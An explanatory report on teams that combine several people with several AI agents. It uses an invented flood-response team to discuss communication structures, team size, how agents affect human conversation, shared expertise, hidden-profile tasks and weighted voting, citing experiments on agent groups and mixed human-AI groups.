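# Teams of several people and several AI agents: expertise, personality, trust, transparency and shared agency

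## What is a mixed team of people and AI agents?

A mixed team is a team of two or more people and two or more AI agents who depend on one another's work towards a common goal. The idea grew out of research on human crews. Psychologists have studied military teams in the field since the 1950s, and the suggestion that a machine might count as a crew member is several decades old. Large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, have strengthened the case for it, because machines built on them can plan, write messages to their teammates and object to a proposal in ordinary language.

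The usual definition of a human-AI team is wider. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies largely about military teams, uses a definition that includes one person working with one AI system. Requiring at least two people and two agents matters because some problems in groups cannot occur in a pair. For example, a person may trust an agent only because a colleague vouches for it, or two agents may make the same mistake and seem to confirm each other.

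An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions over several steps without a person directing each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites an older, much broader definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. Recent definitions are narrower. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires that a language model control the system and that the system keep its state between interactions, make multi-step plans, carry them out with outside tools, and be free to act without approval at each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt by its loop, in which the agent gathers context, acts, observes the outcome and repeats.

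An AI agent does not have to be fully independent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed products, includes systems that do most of their tasks alone but still rely on their principal (the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts) for critical decisions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent, and notes that most systems now called agents do not reach the top. A single system can also have different levels of autonomy for different actions and in relation to different people, so the National Academies suggest asking "autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what". For example, a spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that action, even if it needs permission for others.

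### The flood-response team

This report uses an invented team for its worked examples. A river is rising towards a city, and the team's fifteen members must decide whether to evacuate the hospital district tonight.

Twelve of them are people, in three human groups of four: city engineers, hospital staff and residents' representatives. A human group is a set of people in the team who share a profession, employer or interest that the other people do not. The engineers know the embankments and the pumps. The hospital staff know which patients might not survive a move, and the residents' representatives know which households have no car and which will refuse to leave. The other three members are AI agents. A river forecaster predicts water levels from gauge readings and rainfall, a logistics planner plans vehicles, routes and beds elsewhere, and a critic looks for errors in the other members'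 reasoning and argues against whichever plan is gaining support.

Moving frail patients unnecessarily could harm them, but if the evacuation starts too late, the road may be flooded. Everybody wants to keep deaths down, but the groups can still want different things. If there are too few buses, for example, the residents' representatives may not accept that the hospital gets them first.

Such a team needs protocols, which are agreed rules on who tells whom what and when, or on who may do what. A protocol may be a working practice, such as the engineers calling the hospital before they close a road, or a software standard, such as a fixed format in which the forecaster passes water levels to the planner.

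### Teammate or tool?

The gauge is plainly equipment, so calling the forecaster that reads it a team member needs some justification. Researchers mostly cite interdependence, initiative and persistence.

Interdependence means that each member's work depends on the work of others. In the National Academies' example, an infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map without forming a team with any of them. By the same test, several soldiers who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team. In the flood case, the planner cannot choose routes until the forecaster has predicted which roads will flood, and the forecaster's prediction is poor unless the engineers report which pumps have failed.

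Initiative means that a member can start something nobody asked for at that moment. If the planner learns that a bridge has closed, it can draw up new bus routes and warn the hospital staff, whereas a spreadsheet of routes does nothing until someone opens it. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) emphasize this change in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, describing AI systems as moving from passive tools to active collaborators that take on tasks with loosely stated requirements.

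Persistence is the least discussed of the three. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) point to life span as one way a team differs from tool use, because people form a team on purpose and it usually lasts for more than one exchange.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI systems "teammates". He argues that such words overstate what designers can deliver and will mislead users. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in control. The National Academies committee that reported his objection conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being good teammates. It still defended the word, noting that armed forces have long worked with animals, and that the response to the 2021 collapse of an apartment block in Surfside, Florida, combined soldiers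 and police with search dogs and drones, which did not have to search the way a person would. The committee added that an agent can belong to a team without having the same authority or responsibilities as the people in it.

Experiments have not settled what counts as a team, and the field uses the word loosely. In a large share of the studies that Hughes and Habli examined, the person always made the final decision and could have done the whole task alone, so it is hard to say what made the AI system more than a tool. They calculate that 25 of their 54 studies (46%) would drop out if a team required AI members that bring distinct capabilities and count as more than tools. Because a generous reading of "interdependence" could cover even a calculator, they also question whether a framework built for people helps at all.

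The committee's functional test seems good enough for practical rules. To decide who must tell whom what, or who should check whom, a team needs to know only whose work changes when a given member is wrong or silent. Whether an agent can share a goal the way people do is a separate and harder question.

### Six characteristics and five types

Teams that pass that test can have little else in common. Hughes and Habli describe the differences using six characteristics from Wildman and colleagues' 2012 classification of all-human teams. The table lists the options for each characteristic, with the flood-response team as an example.

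| Characteristic | Options | Flood-response team |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Pooled: members contribute without interacting. Sequential: one must act before the next can. Reciprocal: members go back and forth one to one. Intensive: all work together as a unit. | Intensive |
| Role structure | Functional: expertise prevents members from swapping roles. Divisional: members do different parts, but each could do any part. | Functional |
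| Leadership | External manager, one designated member, temporary (the lead rotates), or distributed (several lead at once). | Not yet settled |
| Communication | Hub-and-wheel: messages pass through a central member. Chain: they go up and down a hierarchy. Star: anyone may address anyone. | Not yet settled |
| Location | Colocated, distributed, or mixed. | Mixed |
| Life span | Ad hoc, for one event, or long term. | Ad hoc |

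Location and life span are hard to apply to studies of teams with AI members. A program has no obvious physical location, and a team formed for an hour-long experiment has no natural life span. Hughes and Habli therefore coded whether the person and the AI system shared an environment and whether the task would be a one-off in real life. They left both characteristics out when they sorted the studies into types.

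The remaining four yielded five types with at least three studies each. In an AI Assistant team (18 studies), one AI system recommends and one person decides. For example, a model labels a photograph of a dog and the person then chooses the breed. In an Ad hoc Dependency team (11 studies), three or more members have roles they cannot swap, and each leads their own part of the job, such as an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer on a reconnaissance flight. In an Ad hoc Forced Dependency team (6 studies), one person and one AI system must go back and forth because neither can finish alone, but one of them stays in charge. In a Paired Equanimity team (4 studies), one person and one AI system do the same job and share the lead, like two players passing the ball in the video game *Rocket League*. A Group Equanimity team (3 studies) works the same way with three or more members.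 For example, three or four people and an AI system each answer a quiz question and then look for a consensus.

The flood-response team comes closest to Ad hoc Dependency. The classification's four characteristics have four, two, four and three options, which allow 96 combinations, but the 54 studies cover only 15 of them. No study had pooled interdependence or an external manager.

Hughes and Habli conclude that findings about one type of team should not be applied freely to another, because an AI Assistant team and a Paired Equanimity team have almost no characteristics in common. The warning is reasonable, but it is based only on their classification, and they did not test whether results from one type fail in another. One person did all the sorting, so a second person might have drawn some of the boundaries between types differently.

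### What the experiments have covered

The evidence is narrower than readers might expect from the word "team". Hughes and Habli searched three databases for work up to April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" in its title or keywords. They kept 53 papers out of 552 records, and these contained 54 experimental studies. They excluded 111 papers that used the phrase but gave no further information about how the people and the AI system worked together.

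Of the 54 studies, 34 put one person with one AI system. The next most common arrangements were two people with one AI system, one person with two, and more than three people with one. Some teams were quite large. In one study, six to eight students did management coursework with a single AI system, and in two others, one player fought alongside five to seven AI teammates in the space game *Netrek*. But no study had more than one person and more than one AI system in the same team.

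The roles were just as uneven. AI members advised others in 32 studies and managed others in 2, while people managed in 20 and advised in 4. No study involved negotiation, which the classification defines as parties in conflict trying to settle their differences, and none gave people and AI members opposing views by design. The review includes nothing like a dispute over buses between the hospital staff and the residents' representatives, with an agent helping one side or both.

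Part of the gap could come from the search phrase, as Hughes and Habli acknowledge, but a broader review suggests that most of it is real. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also searched for words such as "robot", "algorithm", "group" and "cooperation", and ended with 133 empirical papers from 2007 to 2024. They too found little research on several agents working with several people. Their example is an experiment with two people and three agents on backchanneling, the small signals listeners give to show they are following.

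Robotics research has a few more cases under the name "multi-human multi-robot teams". In *TIP*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) had 15 pairs of participants search for threats, each pair with two simulated drones. Over fifteen sessions, each person worked with one drone at a time and heard from their partner how far to trust the other drone. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) studied 18 participants in a task where several operators jointly controlled nine robots to move objects. Both studies are valuable because their teams include several people and several robots. But the drones only highlighted suspected threats on a screen, so that set-up can't show the problems that arise when agents can propose a plan or argue with one another.

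Studies since April 2025 have come closer to teams with several people and several AI agents. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) used teams of three, with either two people and one AI member or one person and two AI members. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) used one AI agent and up to two human collaborators, whom a language model simulated. Other studies used larger mixed groups, but these were hardly teams. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), about five people and five AI players played a word-guessing game one after another, and the people did not know that AI players might be involved. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and 5, 10 or 15 AI agents filled 20-seat rooms, and each participant chose a route individually.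 According to *HAS-Bench* (2026), there was still no unified benchmark in July 2026 for people and several agents acting together in a shared environment.

The flood-response team's fifteen members form 105 pairs: 66 of two people, 36 of a person and an agent, and 3 of two agents. An experiment with one person and one AI system provides evidence only about the 36 pairs of a person and an agent, and it observes them without the other thirteen members. It may well show how an engineer reacts when the forecaster gets a water level wrong, but not what happens after the engineer tells the hospital staff about the error, or when the planner has already built the wrong level into its routes. However solid the experiment, a claim about mixed teams that rests on pairs is therefore a conjecture about what happens when the other members are involved.

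## Who should talk to whom, and how large should the team be?

If all fifteen members of the flood-response team may write to each other, the team has 105 links to maintain. Each member has fourteen possible partners, and halving 15 × 14 avoids counting each pair twice. A team of n members has n(n − 1)/2 links, so the number of links grows faster than the team. A sixteenth member adds fifteen links, and a team of thirty has 435.

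Nobody can follow that many conversations while a river is rising, so larger teams usually route messages through a few members. They can appoint one coordinator, who receives every message and passes it to whoever needs it. Or they can set up a hierarchy, such as one with a lead engineer above the other engineers, the three agents and the heads of the two remaining groups. Either way, fourteen links connect all fifteen members, but messages take longer routes. In this hierarchy, a residents' representative who knows about a flooded underpass can reach a nurse only through the head of her own group, then the lead engineer, then the head of the hospital group.

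Organizational psychologists also study multiteam systems, in which several teams have their own goals but depend on one another to reach a common one. Firefighters, an ambulance crew and a surgical team who treat the same crash victim form such a system. The three human groups in the flood-response team do too. Each group can choose a liaison, a member who speaks for it to the rest of the team and reports back what the others say.

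The number of links then falls to 33. Four people who all talk to one another have six links, which makes 18 across the three groups. The three liaisons and three agents also all talk to one another, which adds 15. Another nurse would add four links and another agent six, whereas either would add 15 if everyone talked to everyone.

| Arrangement | Links | Most steps between two members | Pairs that lose contact if the best-connected member drops out |
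|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 105 | 1 | 0 |
| One coordinator relays | 14 | 2 | 91 |
| Hierarchy under a lead engineer | 14 | 4 | 79 |
| Groups with liaisons | 33 | 3 | 33 |

The liaisons save work, but 72 pairs have no direct link and depend on what the liaisons choose to pass on. Suppose a nurse tells the hospital's liaison that her ward can be empty in four hours if six of the ambulances carry ventilators. The busy liaison passes on only "four hours", and the planner builds its timetable on that figure. Even the critic has little chance of finding this mistake, because nobody outside the hospital group saw the condition.

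Small losses also add up, because a message between ordinary members of different groups passes through two liaisons. If each liaison keeps nine in ten of the important details, about 81% arrive. A liaison may also filter messages to serve their own group's interests. For example, a residents' liaison who wants more buses has a reason not to mention how many households have already found a lift. Letting senders see the relayed version of their message would help, since the nurse would notice at once that the ventilators had been left out. The team could also let anyone bypass the liaisons when there is immediate danger to life.

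### Experiments with agents alone

The closest comparison of these arrangements comes from agent-only groups. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small crop of a hidden national flag and asked the group to name the country. Every agent first guessed alone, then the group exchanged guesses under one of three rules. In the pairwise version, one randomly chosen agent at a time sent its guess to another. In the broadcast version, every agent saw all the others' reports in each round. In the manager version, the agents reported to a manager that saw no part of the flag and gave the final answer.

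The manager version resembles a team with a single coordinator, and the broadcast version resembles a team in which everyone talks to everyone. Pavlova and Tanaka compared all three versions with eight agents over 60 trials. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the manager, it named the right country 57% of the time, against about 48% for the older GPT-4o managing the same agents, which is a modest gap for 60 trials. Without a manager, all-GPT-4o groups did better than all-GPT-5.4 groups in the pairwise version but worse in the broadcast version. The results suggest that a team with a coordinator should choose that coordinator carefully, but they don't show that teams should always have one or never have one.

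In pairwise runs with GPT-4o, accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. Thomson Reuters reported that the researchers had expected it to level off. Small groups often failed by agreeing on the wrong country, while large ones more often split into two camps. In one example with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence, sixteen agreed on France, and sixty-four split between France and Peru, whose flag is also red and white.

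Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a simple model. Some crops convince an agent of the true country, some convince it of a plausible rival, and the rest leave it undecided, so it copies others. In one version, the shares are about 29%, 16% and 55%. Going from four agents to sixteen then cuts the chance that nobody holds a crop of the first kind from 25% to 0.4%, but it also cuts the chance that nobody holds a misleading crop from 50% to 6%. In a large group, both camps therefore have members whose own evidence keeps them from changing their minds, and each camp goes on persuading the undecided. In the model, this lowers average accuracy only if the undecided agents also favor one country over the other.

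The peak at 16 therefore depends on how often the evidence misleads, so a team of fifteen can't treat it as a safety limit. It also comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed agents from their game. *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, an article in the trade magazine destinationCRM, nevertheless turns the results into advice for companies. It quotes Tanaka comparing extra agents to extra employees, who do not automatically make a company more effective.

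Pavlova and Tanaka consider a split group less dangerous than one that agrees on a false answer, because some members of the split group still hold the right one. If all fifteen members of the flood-response team quickly agree that the hospital road will stay dry, they may be worse off than if they were still arguing about it.

In the broadcast version with eight agents, the best groups mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The two models were about equally accurate when they worked alone from the same crops, but GPT-4o's wrong answers tended to fit the colors it could see, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that did not fit them.

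The researchers also gave a revealing crop of the German flag to one agent at a time in a group of eight. The group gained most when the crop went to an agent whose messages could reach the others quickly. Two other agents had started with the same evidence, so that agent's advantage over them came from its place in the order of messages. In the flood-response team, an engineer who has seen water seeping through the embankment should therefore report it before the general discussion starts, however much weight the others give to an engineer's opinion. Such a report may have less effect in a bigger group. When one in every eight agents received the crop, average accuracy improved by 40% in groups of eight but only by about 17% in groups of 128.

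### Where people and agents differ

Agents can also coordinate badly without misleading evidence. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, April 2026) compares language models with people in a number game. Without talking, each member of a group of 2 to 17 picks a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn only whether the total is too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much. The models played under the same conditions as people in an experiment published in 2011.

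When players learned the size of the error, people in groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds on average. Groups built on a single model needed between 5.0 and 11.3, depending on the model and the prompt. In groups of 10 to 17, people needed 11.1 rounds, and the models needed between 11.6 and the maximum of 15. But when players heard only "too high" or "too low", every model was faster on average than people in the smallest groups.

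The models' main problem was changing their numbers too much. If the total was 100 too high, a human group typically came down by about 77, and a group of models by about 139. In the largest groups, 19% of the people kept the same number for a whole game, so the others had fewer changes to adjust to. No model ever did this. The people also improved from game to game, while the models mostly did not. When Maini and colleagues trained a smaller model to keep its number more often, it did best at intermediate settings, where it sometimes changed its number and sometimes kept it.

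The flood-response team could have the same problem. Suppose the north bridge is jammed, so the planner sends every bus to the south bridge while the engineers send their trucks there too. The south bridge then jams, and both may move everything back. Letting only one member change the routes at a time would prevent this, and so would requiring some vehicles to keep their route whatever happens.

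Mixing different models helped in the Flag Game but not in the number game, possibly because the flag players hold different pieces of evidence, so models that make different mistakes can correct one another. The number players all receive the same feedback and mainly need to settle on steady choices. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it suggests choosing a varied team to pool evidence, not to solve a timing problem.

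Maini and colleagues' comparison is also the most direct reason not to apply agent-only results to people, since agents and people behaved differently under the same rules. They also read at different speeds. If all fifteen members post a report and everyone reads the others, each round requires 210 readings. An agent can read fourteen reports in seconds, but a nurse with patients to move cannot. Agents in these games also have no colleagues to protect and nothing to gain from who gets the buses.

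Even so, adding collaborators with relevant knowledge can lower a team's performance if the team has no way to coordinate their contributions. Kotalwar and colleagues found this in 1,482 sessions with simulated people. Average performance rose when teams had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions. The improvement was clearest in three-person teams.

None of these experiments gives a maximum size for a mixed team. Before adding a sixteenth member, the flood-response team should ask whether the newcomer knows something nobody else does, and which member will have time to listen.

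### How an agent changes talk among people

An agent's messages can affect how the people around it talk to one another. The link count doesn't capture this because it treats every message as equal. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, randomly assigned 80 undergraduates to 33 groups. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other sixteen had two students and an AI teammate. The AI had the persona of a fellow student and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Each group had about 18 minutes of text chat to decide whether to send rescuers up a mountain to a stranded climber.

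*The Loudest Voice in the Room* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the AI contributed the most in all sixteen groups that had one, but its messages contained less new information than the students'. The researchers used software to measure how far each member's messages picked up on what the others had written. The students' average score was 0.098 in the all-human groups and 0.065 in the groups with an AI, about a third lower. How far others picked up on a student's messages also fell, from 0.099 to 0.068. Students with an AI teammate reported less belonging (4.58 against 5.27), although the difference was borderline after correction for multiple tests. The gap did not widen during the session, so the researchers concluded that the effect was immediate.

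The comparison is harder to interpret because a student in an all-human group had two other students to respond to, while a student with an AI teammate had only one. Adding groups of two students without an AI, or three students with one, would help separate the effect of the agent from the effect of having fewer people. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the groups were newly formed, without leaders or agreed roles, and that a more capable or quieter agent might have had a different effect. The session was also short. *Out of sync* (2026), a classroom study with an AI teammate, lasted five weeks, but it is mainly about the agents' personalities.

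A very different task produced similar results. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI agent served as a crew's thrust pilot. It spoke more often and for longer than the people did, yet crews with the agent communicated less than all-human crews. The study suggests that this may have contributed to their lower performance, but struggling could also have led the crews to talk less. Both kinds of crew talked more when the rules on communication were more open, so a team can influence how much its members talk by changing those rules.

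People's own reports of working with AI are consistent with this. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomized trial with undergraduates, members of all-human teams reported more mutual learning and said their teams considered ideas more inclusively. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than a thousand desk workers, in which trust and coordination were at least 20% lower where people turned to AI instead of a colleague. The survey can't show whether the AI use or the distrust came first, because people who already distrust their colleagues have more reason to ask a machine.

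Adding an agent doesn't always make people talk to one another less. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) added AI participants to online discussions. The share of people who posted and received no reply was 63% without AI and 21% with AI participants that had personas. People replied to one another about as often with these participants as without AI (0.50 replies per participant, against 0.48), but only 0.35 times with a generic AI. The results may differ from those of the Irvine groups because many posts in an online discussion would have gone unanswered anyway, whereas three people in a live chat are already waiting for one another's replies.

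An agent can also influence conversations it takes no part in. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomized experiments. In the first, participants answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to sound either empathic or formal. Each participant then discussed the task face to face with another person. The researchers excluded vocabulary that anyone doing the task would share, and found that participants still used some of the AI's words in these conversations.

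In the second experiment, teams of three or four people worked on a puzzle with a voice assistant. An earlier account, *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, covers 20 such teams and reports that they adopted terms the assistant introduced, even though it gave some teams misleading information. Riedl and colleagues detected the assistant's influence on language and attention even when people reported little trust in it.

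In the 33-link arrangement with liaisons, agents can still influence the people's own conversations, even though nine of the twelve people have no direct link to any agent. For example, if the planner labels a street "low priority" and the residents' liaison repeats the phrase to her group, the group hears the planner's judgment without its reasons. The liaison could ask what the label means before she passes it on.

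There is still a good case for letting people talk to one another without agents some of the time. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) argues that opportunities to talk to one another are part of people's well-being, and that AI that mimics humans must not disturb these opportunities. It also notes that informal talk helps people judge how far to trust an AI system, since they often rely on what colleagues think of it. The paper makes a design argument and does not test how much talk is enough.

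### Limits on an agent's share of the talk

Limiting an agent's share of turns, for example to about 30%, is a simple way to protect talk among people. The best support for such a cap comes from the sixteen Irvine groups with an AI. SmarterArticles reports that students felt less valued in groups where the AI had a larger share of the conversation, with a correlation of −0.52. Because there were so few groups, the true relationship could be strong or close to zero. A rough 95% interval, counting each group once, runs from −0.81 to −0.03.

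The cause is uncertain as well. As Graffius points out, the researchers observed how much the AI talked but never varied it. Students who did not get along may have written less, which would have left the AI with a larger share of the conversation. No experiment appears to support the 30% figure.

Two studies instead limited how many messages an agent could post before another participant wrote something. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), an agent could post at most three messages until a person posted. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used the same rule, except that a message from any other participant reset the count. Both studies compared agents that took different stances, and they used the limit to stop talkative agents from distorting the comparison. Neither compared groups with and without the limit,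 so they can't show whether it helps.

The three-message rule also lets agents write most of the conversation. An agent that posts three messages after every human message stays within the limit and writes 75% of the messages. With three such agents, their combined share could reach 90%. If a message from another agent resets the count, two agents could keep posting indefinitely without any person writing.

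A 30% cap has a similar problem in larger teams. In a group of three, it holds the agent to slightly less than an equal share. In the flood-response team, three agents capped at 30% each could take 90% of the turns and leave 10% for twelve people. The cap should therefore apply to the agents together. Even a joint cap of 30% would allow each agent more turns than the average person, because agents make up only 20% of the members.

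Limiting the length of messages doesn't solve the problem either. The Irvine researchers limited their AI to 50 tokens per message, roughly 40 words, and it still contributed more than anyone else. Its messages also contained little new information, so a rule about content might work better than one about quantity. The forecaster, for instance, could post to the whole team only when its prediction has changed enough to affect a route or a departure time, and put everything else on a page members can open when they need it.

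Any cap on the agents' turns needs an exception for urgent warnings, because the forecaster must be able to report a failing embankment even if the agents have no turns left. To test whether a cap helps, researchers would need to randomly assign different caps to teams with the same number of people. They would also need to measure how good the decisions were, since people might reply to one another more often and still choose the wrong road.

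## How does the team find and use the right expertise?

No member of the flood-response team can learn everything the others know before the river peaks, so each mainly needs to know whom to ask. Psychologists use the term "transactive memory" for a team's shared knowledge of which member knows what. Daniel Wegner and his colleagues introduced the idea in the 1980s to describe couples who divide up what they remember. One partner may keep track of bills while the other remembers birthdays.

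Researchers usually look for three signs of a transactive memory: specialization, credibility and coordination. Specialization means that members know different things, so the nurses don't need to know the pumps if the engineers do. Credibility means that members rely on what the others know, as when the planner uses the forecaster's water levels to build its routes without redoing the prediction. Coordination means that knowledge reaches the right task in time. If a bus driver asks whether the underpass is dry, the question should go to the engineer who inspected it.

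A team can have excellent specialists and still fail to use their expertise where it is needed. According to earlier research cited in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, a team must identify where knowledge exists, recognize where the work needs it, and bring the two together.

AI agents make the first of these steps harder. Teammates can tell roughly what a nurse knows from her job title, but a language model answers questions about embankments and ventilators equally fluently, so they can't tell from its fluency which subject it knows better. An agent's developer may also replace its underlying model, and what the team has learned about the agent's strengths may then no longer hold.

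### Facts that only one member knows

A team can also choose badly even when every member reasons well. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how AI agents collaborate, includes a task called a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus devised for human groups in 1985. In this task, the facts everyone knows favor a poor option, and no member alone knows enough of the other facts to identify the best one. The group can find it only by pooling what its members know separately.

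Suppose four members of the flood-response team must choose between a river road and a hill road. All four know that the river road is shorter, wider and better lit, but that the hill road has no bridges. Each also knows a different fact that favors the hill road. An engineer has seen the embankment seeping beside the river road, and a nurse knows that a clinic on the hill can power ventilators. A residents' representative knows of a school on the hill with six minibuses, and the forecaster expects the rain to ease there first.

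If all these facts matter equally, each member sees three reasons for the river road and two for the hill road. Together, they have the same three reasons for the river road but five for the hill road. If they voted before talking, they would all choose the wrong road, and giving the best-informed member more votes wouldn't change the result.

Talking may not be enough either, because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up than a fact only one member knows. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to one member comes up only 30% of the time. After the discussion, each member knows an average of 2.9 reasons for the hill road, still slightly fewer than the three for the river road. In a team of fifteen, a fact known to everyone would come up more than 99% of the time, but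 a fact known to one member would still come up only 30% of the time.

AI agents have this problem too, even though they read faster than people. A 2025 benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks found that groups of leading models failed to combine scattered information in much the same way as people do. Chen and colleagues suggest useful measures, such as how often messages contain important facts that only some members hold, and how many members change their vote after the discussion. If nobody in the flood-response team changes their mind, they may have agreed for good reasons, or they may have learned nothing new.

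### When does a vote beat the expert?

When members disagree, the simplest way to combine their opinions is an equal vote. For example, three members might independently predict whether the hospital road will be under water by midnight. One, an expert, is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time.

The majority is right in three situations:

| Who is right | Calculation | Probability |
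|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 32.4% |
| The expert and exactly one other member | 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 43.2% |
| Only the two other members | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 3.6% |
| **Total** | | **79.2%** |

The team would do better to ask only the expert. In 14.4% of cases the other two members outvote her when she is right, while in 3.6% they correct her mistakes.

A weighted vote solves this. If a member is right with probability p, their vote should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds that they are right. The expert's odds are 9 to 1, which gives her a weight of about 2.20. Each of the others has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of about 0.41. Their combined weight is only 0.81, so they can't outvote her, and the team is again right 90% of the time.

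The formula uses logarithms because the odds from independent judgments multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Suppose flooding and staying dry were equally likely beforehand. If the expert predicts a flood and both others predict a dry road, the odds of a flood are 9 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.5, or 4 to 1. The two dissenters have reduced the probability of a flood from 90% to 80%, which is a good reason to prepare for a dry road but not to expect one. A member who only guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

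In this example, the weighted vote is only as accurate as the expert. The team can improve on her only if the other two members are more accurate. If each is right more than 75% of the time, the team should choose their answer when they agree with each other against her. If each is right 80% of the time, even an equal vote is right 92.8% of the time.

#### Members who make the same mistakes

These figures assume that members make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for agents built on the same model. If the two weaker members are such agents and always give the same answer, that answer wins every vote, and the majority is right only 60% of the time instead of 79.2%.

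Even with these weights, six copies of the weaker agent can outvote the expert, because their combined weight is 2.43, although they contribute only one opinion between them. The team should therefore count agents that always answer alike as a single voter, and reduce the weight of those that often do.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because some problems are hard for all of them. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave 100 math problems to four language models from two companies. Working alone, the models solved 73.5%, 59.5%, 37.5% and 33.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, at least one model would have been right on 95.5% of the problems, but the actual figure was 79%. Variety should help more when models make different mistakes, as they did in the Flag Game.

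#### Different experts for different questions

Even correct weights can mislead if they are based on each member's average accuracy. Suppose half of the team's questions are about water and half are about patients. The forecaster is right 90% of the time about water and 60% about patients, and a nurse is right 60% of the time about water and 90% about patients. A third member is right 60% of the time about both.

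On average, the forecaster and the nurse are each right 75% of the time, so each gets a weight of 1.10, while the third member gets 0.41. Any two members can then outvote the other, so the weighted vote is the same as an ordinary majority vote and is right 79.2% of the time. If the team instead sends each question to the member who is good at that type, which computer scientists call routing, it is right 90% of the time.

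Routing depends on recognizing each question's type. In this example, if the team sends a share e of its questions to the wrong specialist, its accuracy is 90% − 30% × e, so routing remains better than voting until about 36% of questions are misrouted. Mistakes are most likely with questions that belong to two fields, such as whether a patient can survive a slow journey through shallow water.

### Agents that compromise with their expert

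Routing would be unnecessary if a team could identify its expert through discussion and then listen to that expert. Pappu and colleagues tested whether AI agents do this without assigned roles. Four agents each answered a problem alone, discussed it for four rounds, and then answered again. The majority answer from this last step became the team's answer.

Some teams did ranking exercises taken from research on human teams. In one, a crew has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank fifteen items by how much they would help it survive. The researchers gave one agent the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. They scored each team by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position, so lower scores are better.

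The expert alone scored about 15, and teams that didn't know who the expert was scored 25.1. Other teams got a prompt that identified the expert and told them to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging, but they still scored 25.4. In a similar exercise about a yacht fire, teams that knew who the expert was scored 30.6, and the expert alone scored 20.0.

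The loss came mainly from how the other agents treated the expert. Discussion alone doesn't explain it, because when all four agents had the expert's information, they scored 16.2 on the Moon exercise. In one conversation, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits already controlled their temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed a compromise ranking for the heater.

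Pappu and colleagues used a language model to label such responses in the transcripts, and two people checked a sample of 50 conversations. Teams that compromised more did worse in the Moon exercise (a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the loss) and in an exercise about choosing a student president (0.69). Teams that deferred to the expert did better in both. The pattern was similar in the yacht exercise but not statistically significant. The gap between the team and its expert also grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents.

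The same habit could be dangerous in the flood-response team. Suppose an engineer with the latest readings expects the river to reach 4.2 meters, and two members with older figures expect 3.6. The average is 3.8. If the hospital road floods at 4.0 meters, a team that relied on the average would keep the road open, although the best evidence supports closing it.

#### How large is the loss?

The paper's best-known figures come from five standard AI tests, on which teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%. These figures compare the team with the score it would get if it picked a model with the right answer whenever there was one, not with the score of its best model. Nobody could make those picks without the answer key. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

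| Test | Best single model | Equal vote without discussion | Discussion, expert not named | Discussion, expert named | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many academic subjects) | 86.5 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78 | 73 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29 | 14 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
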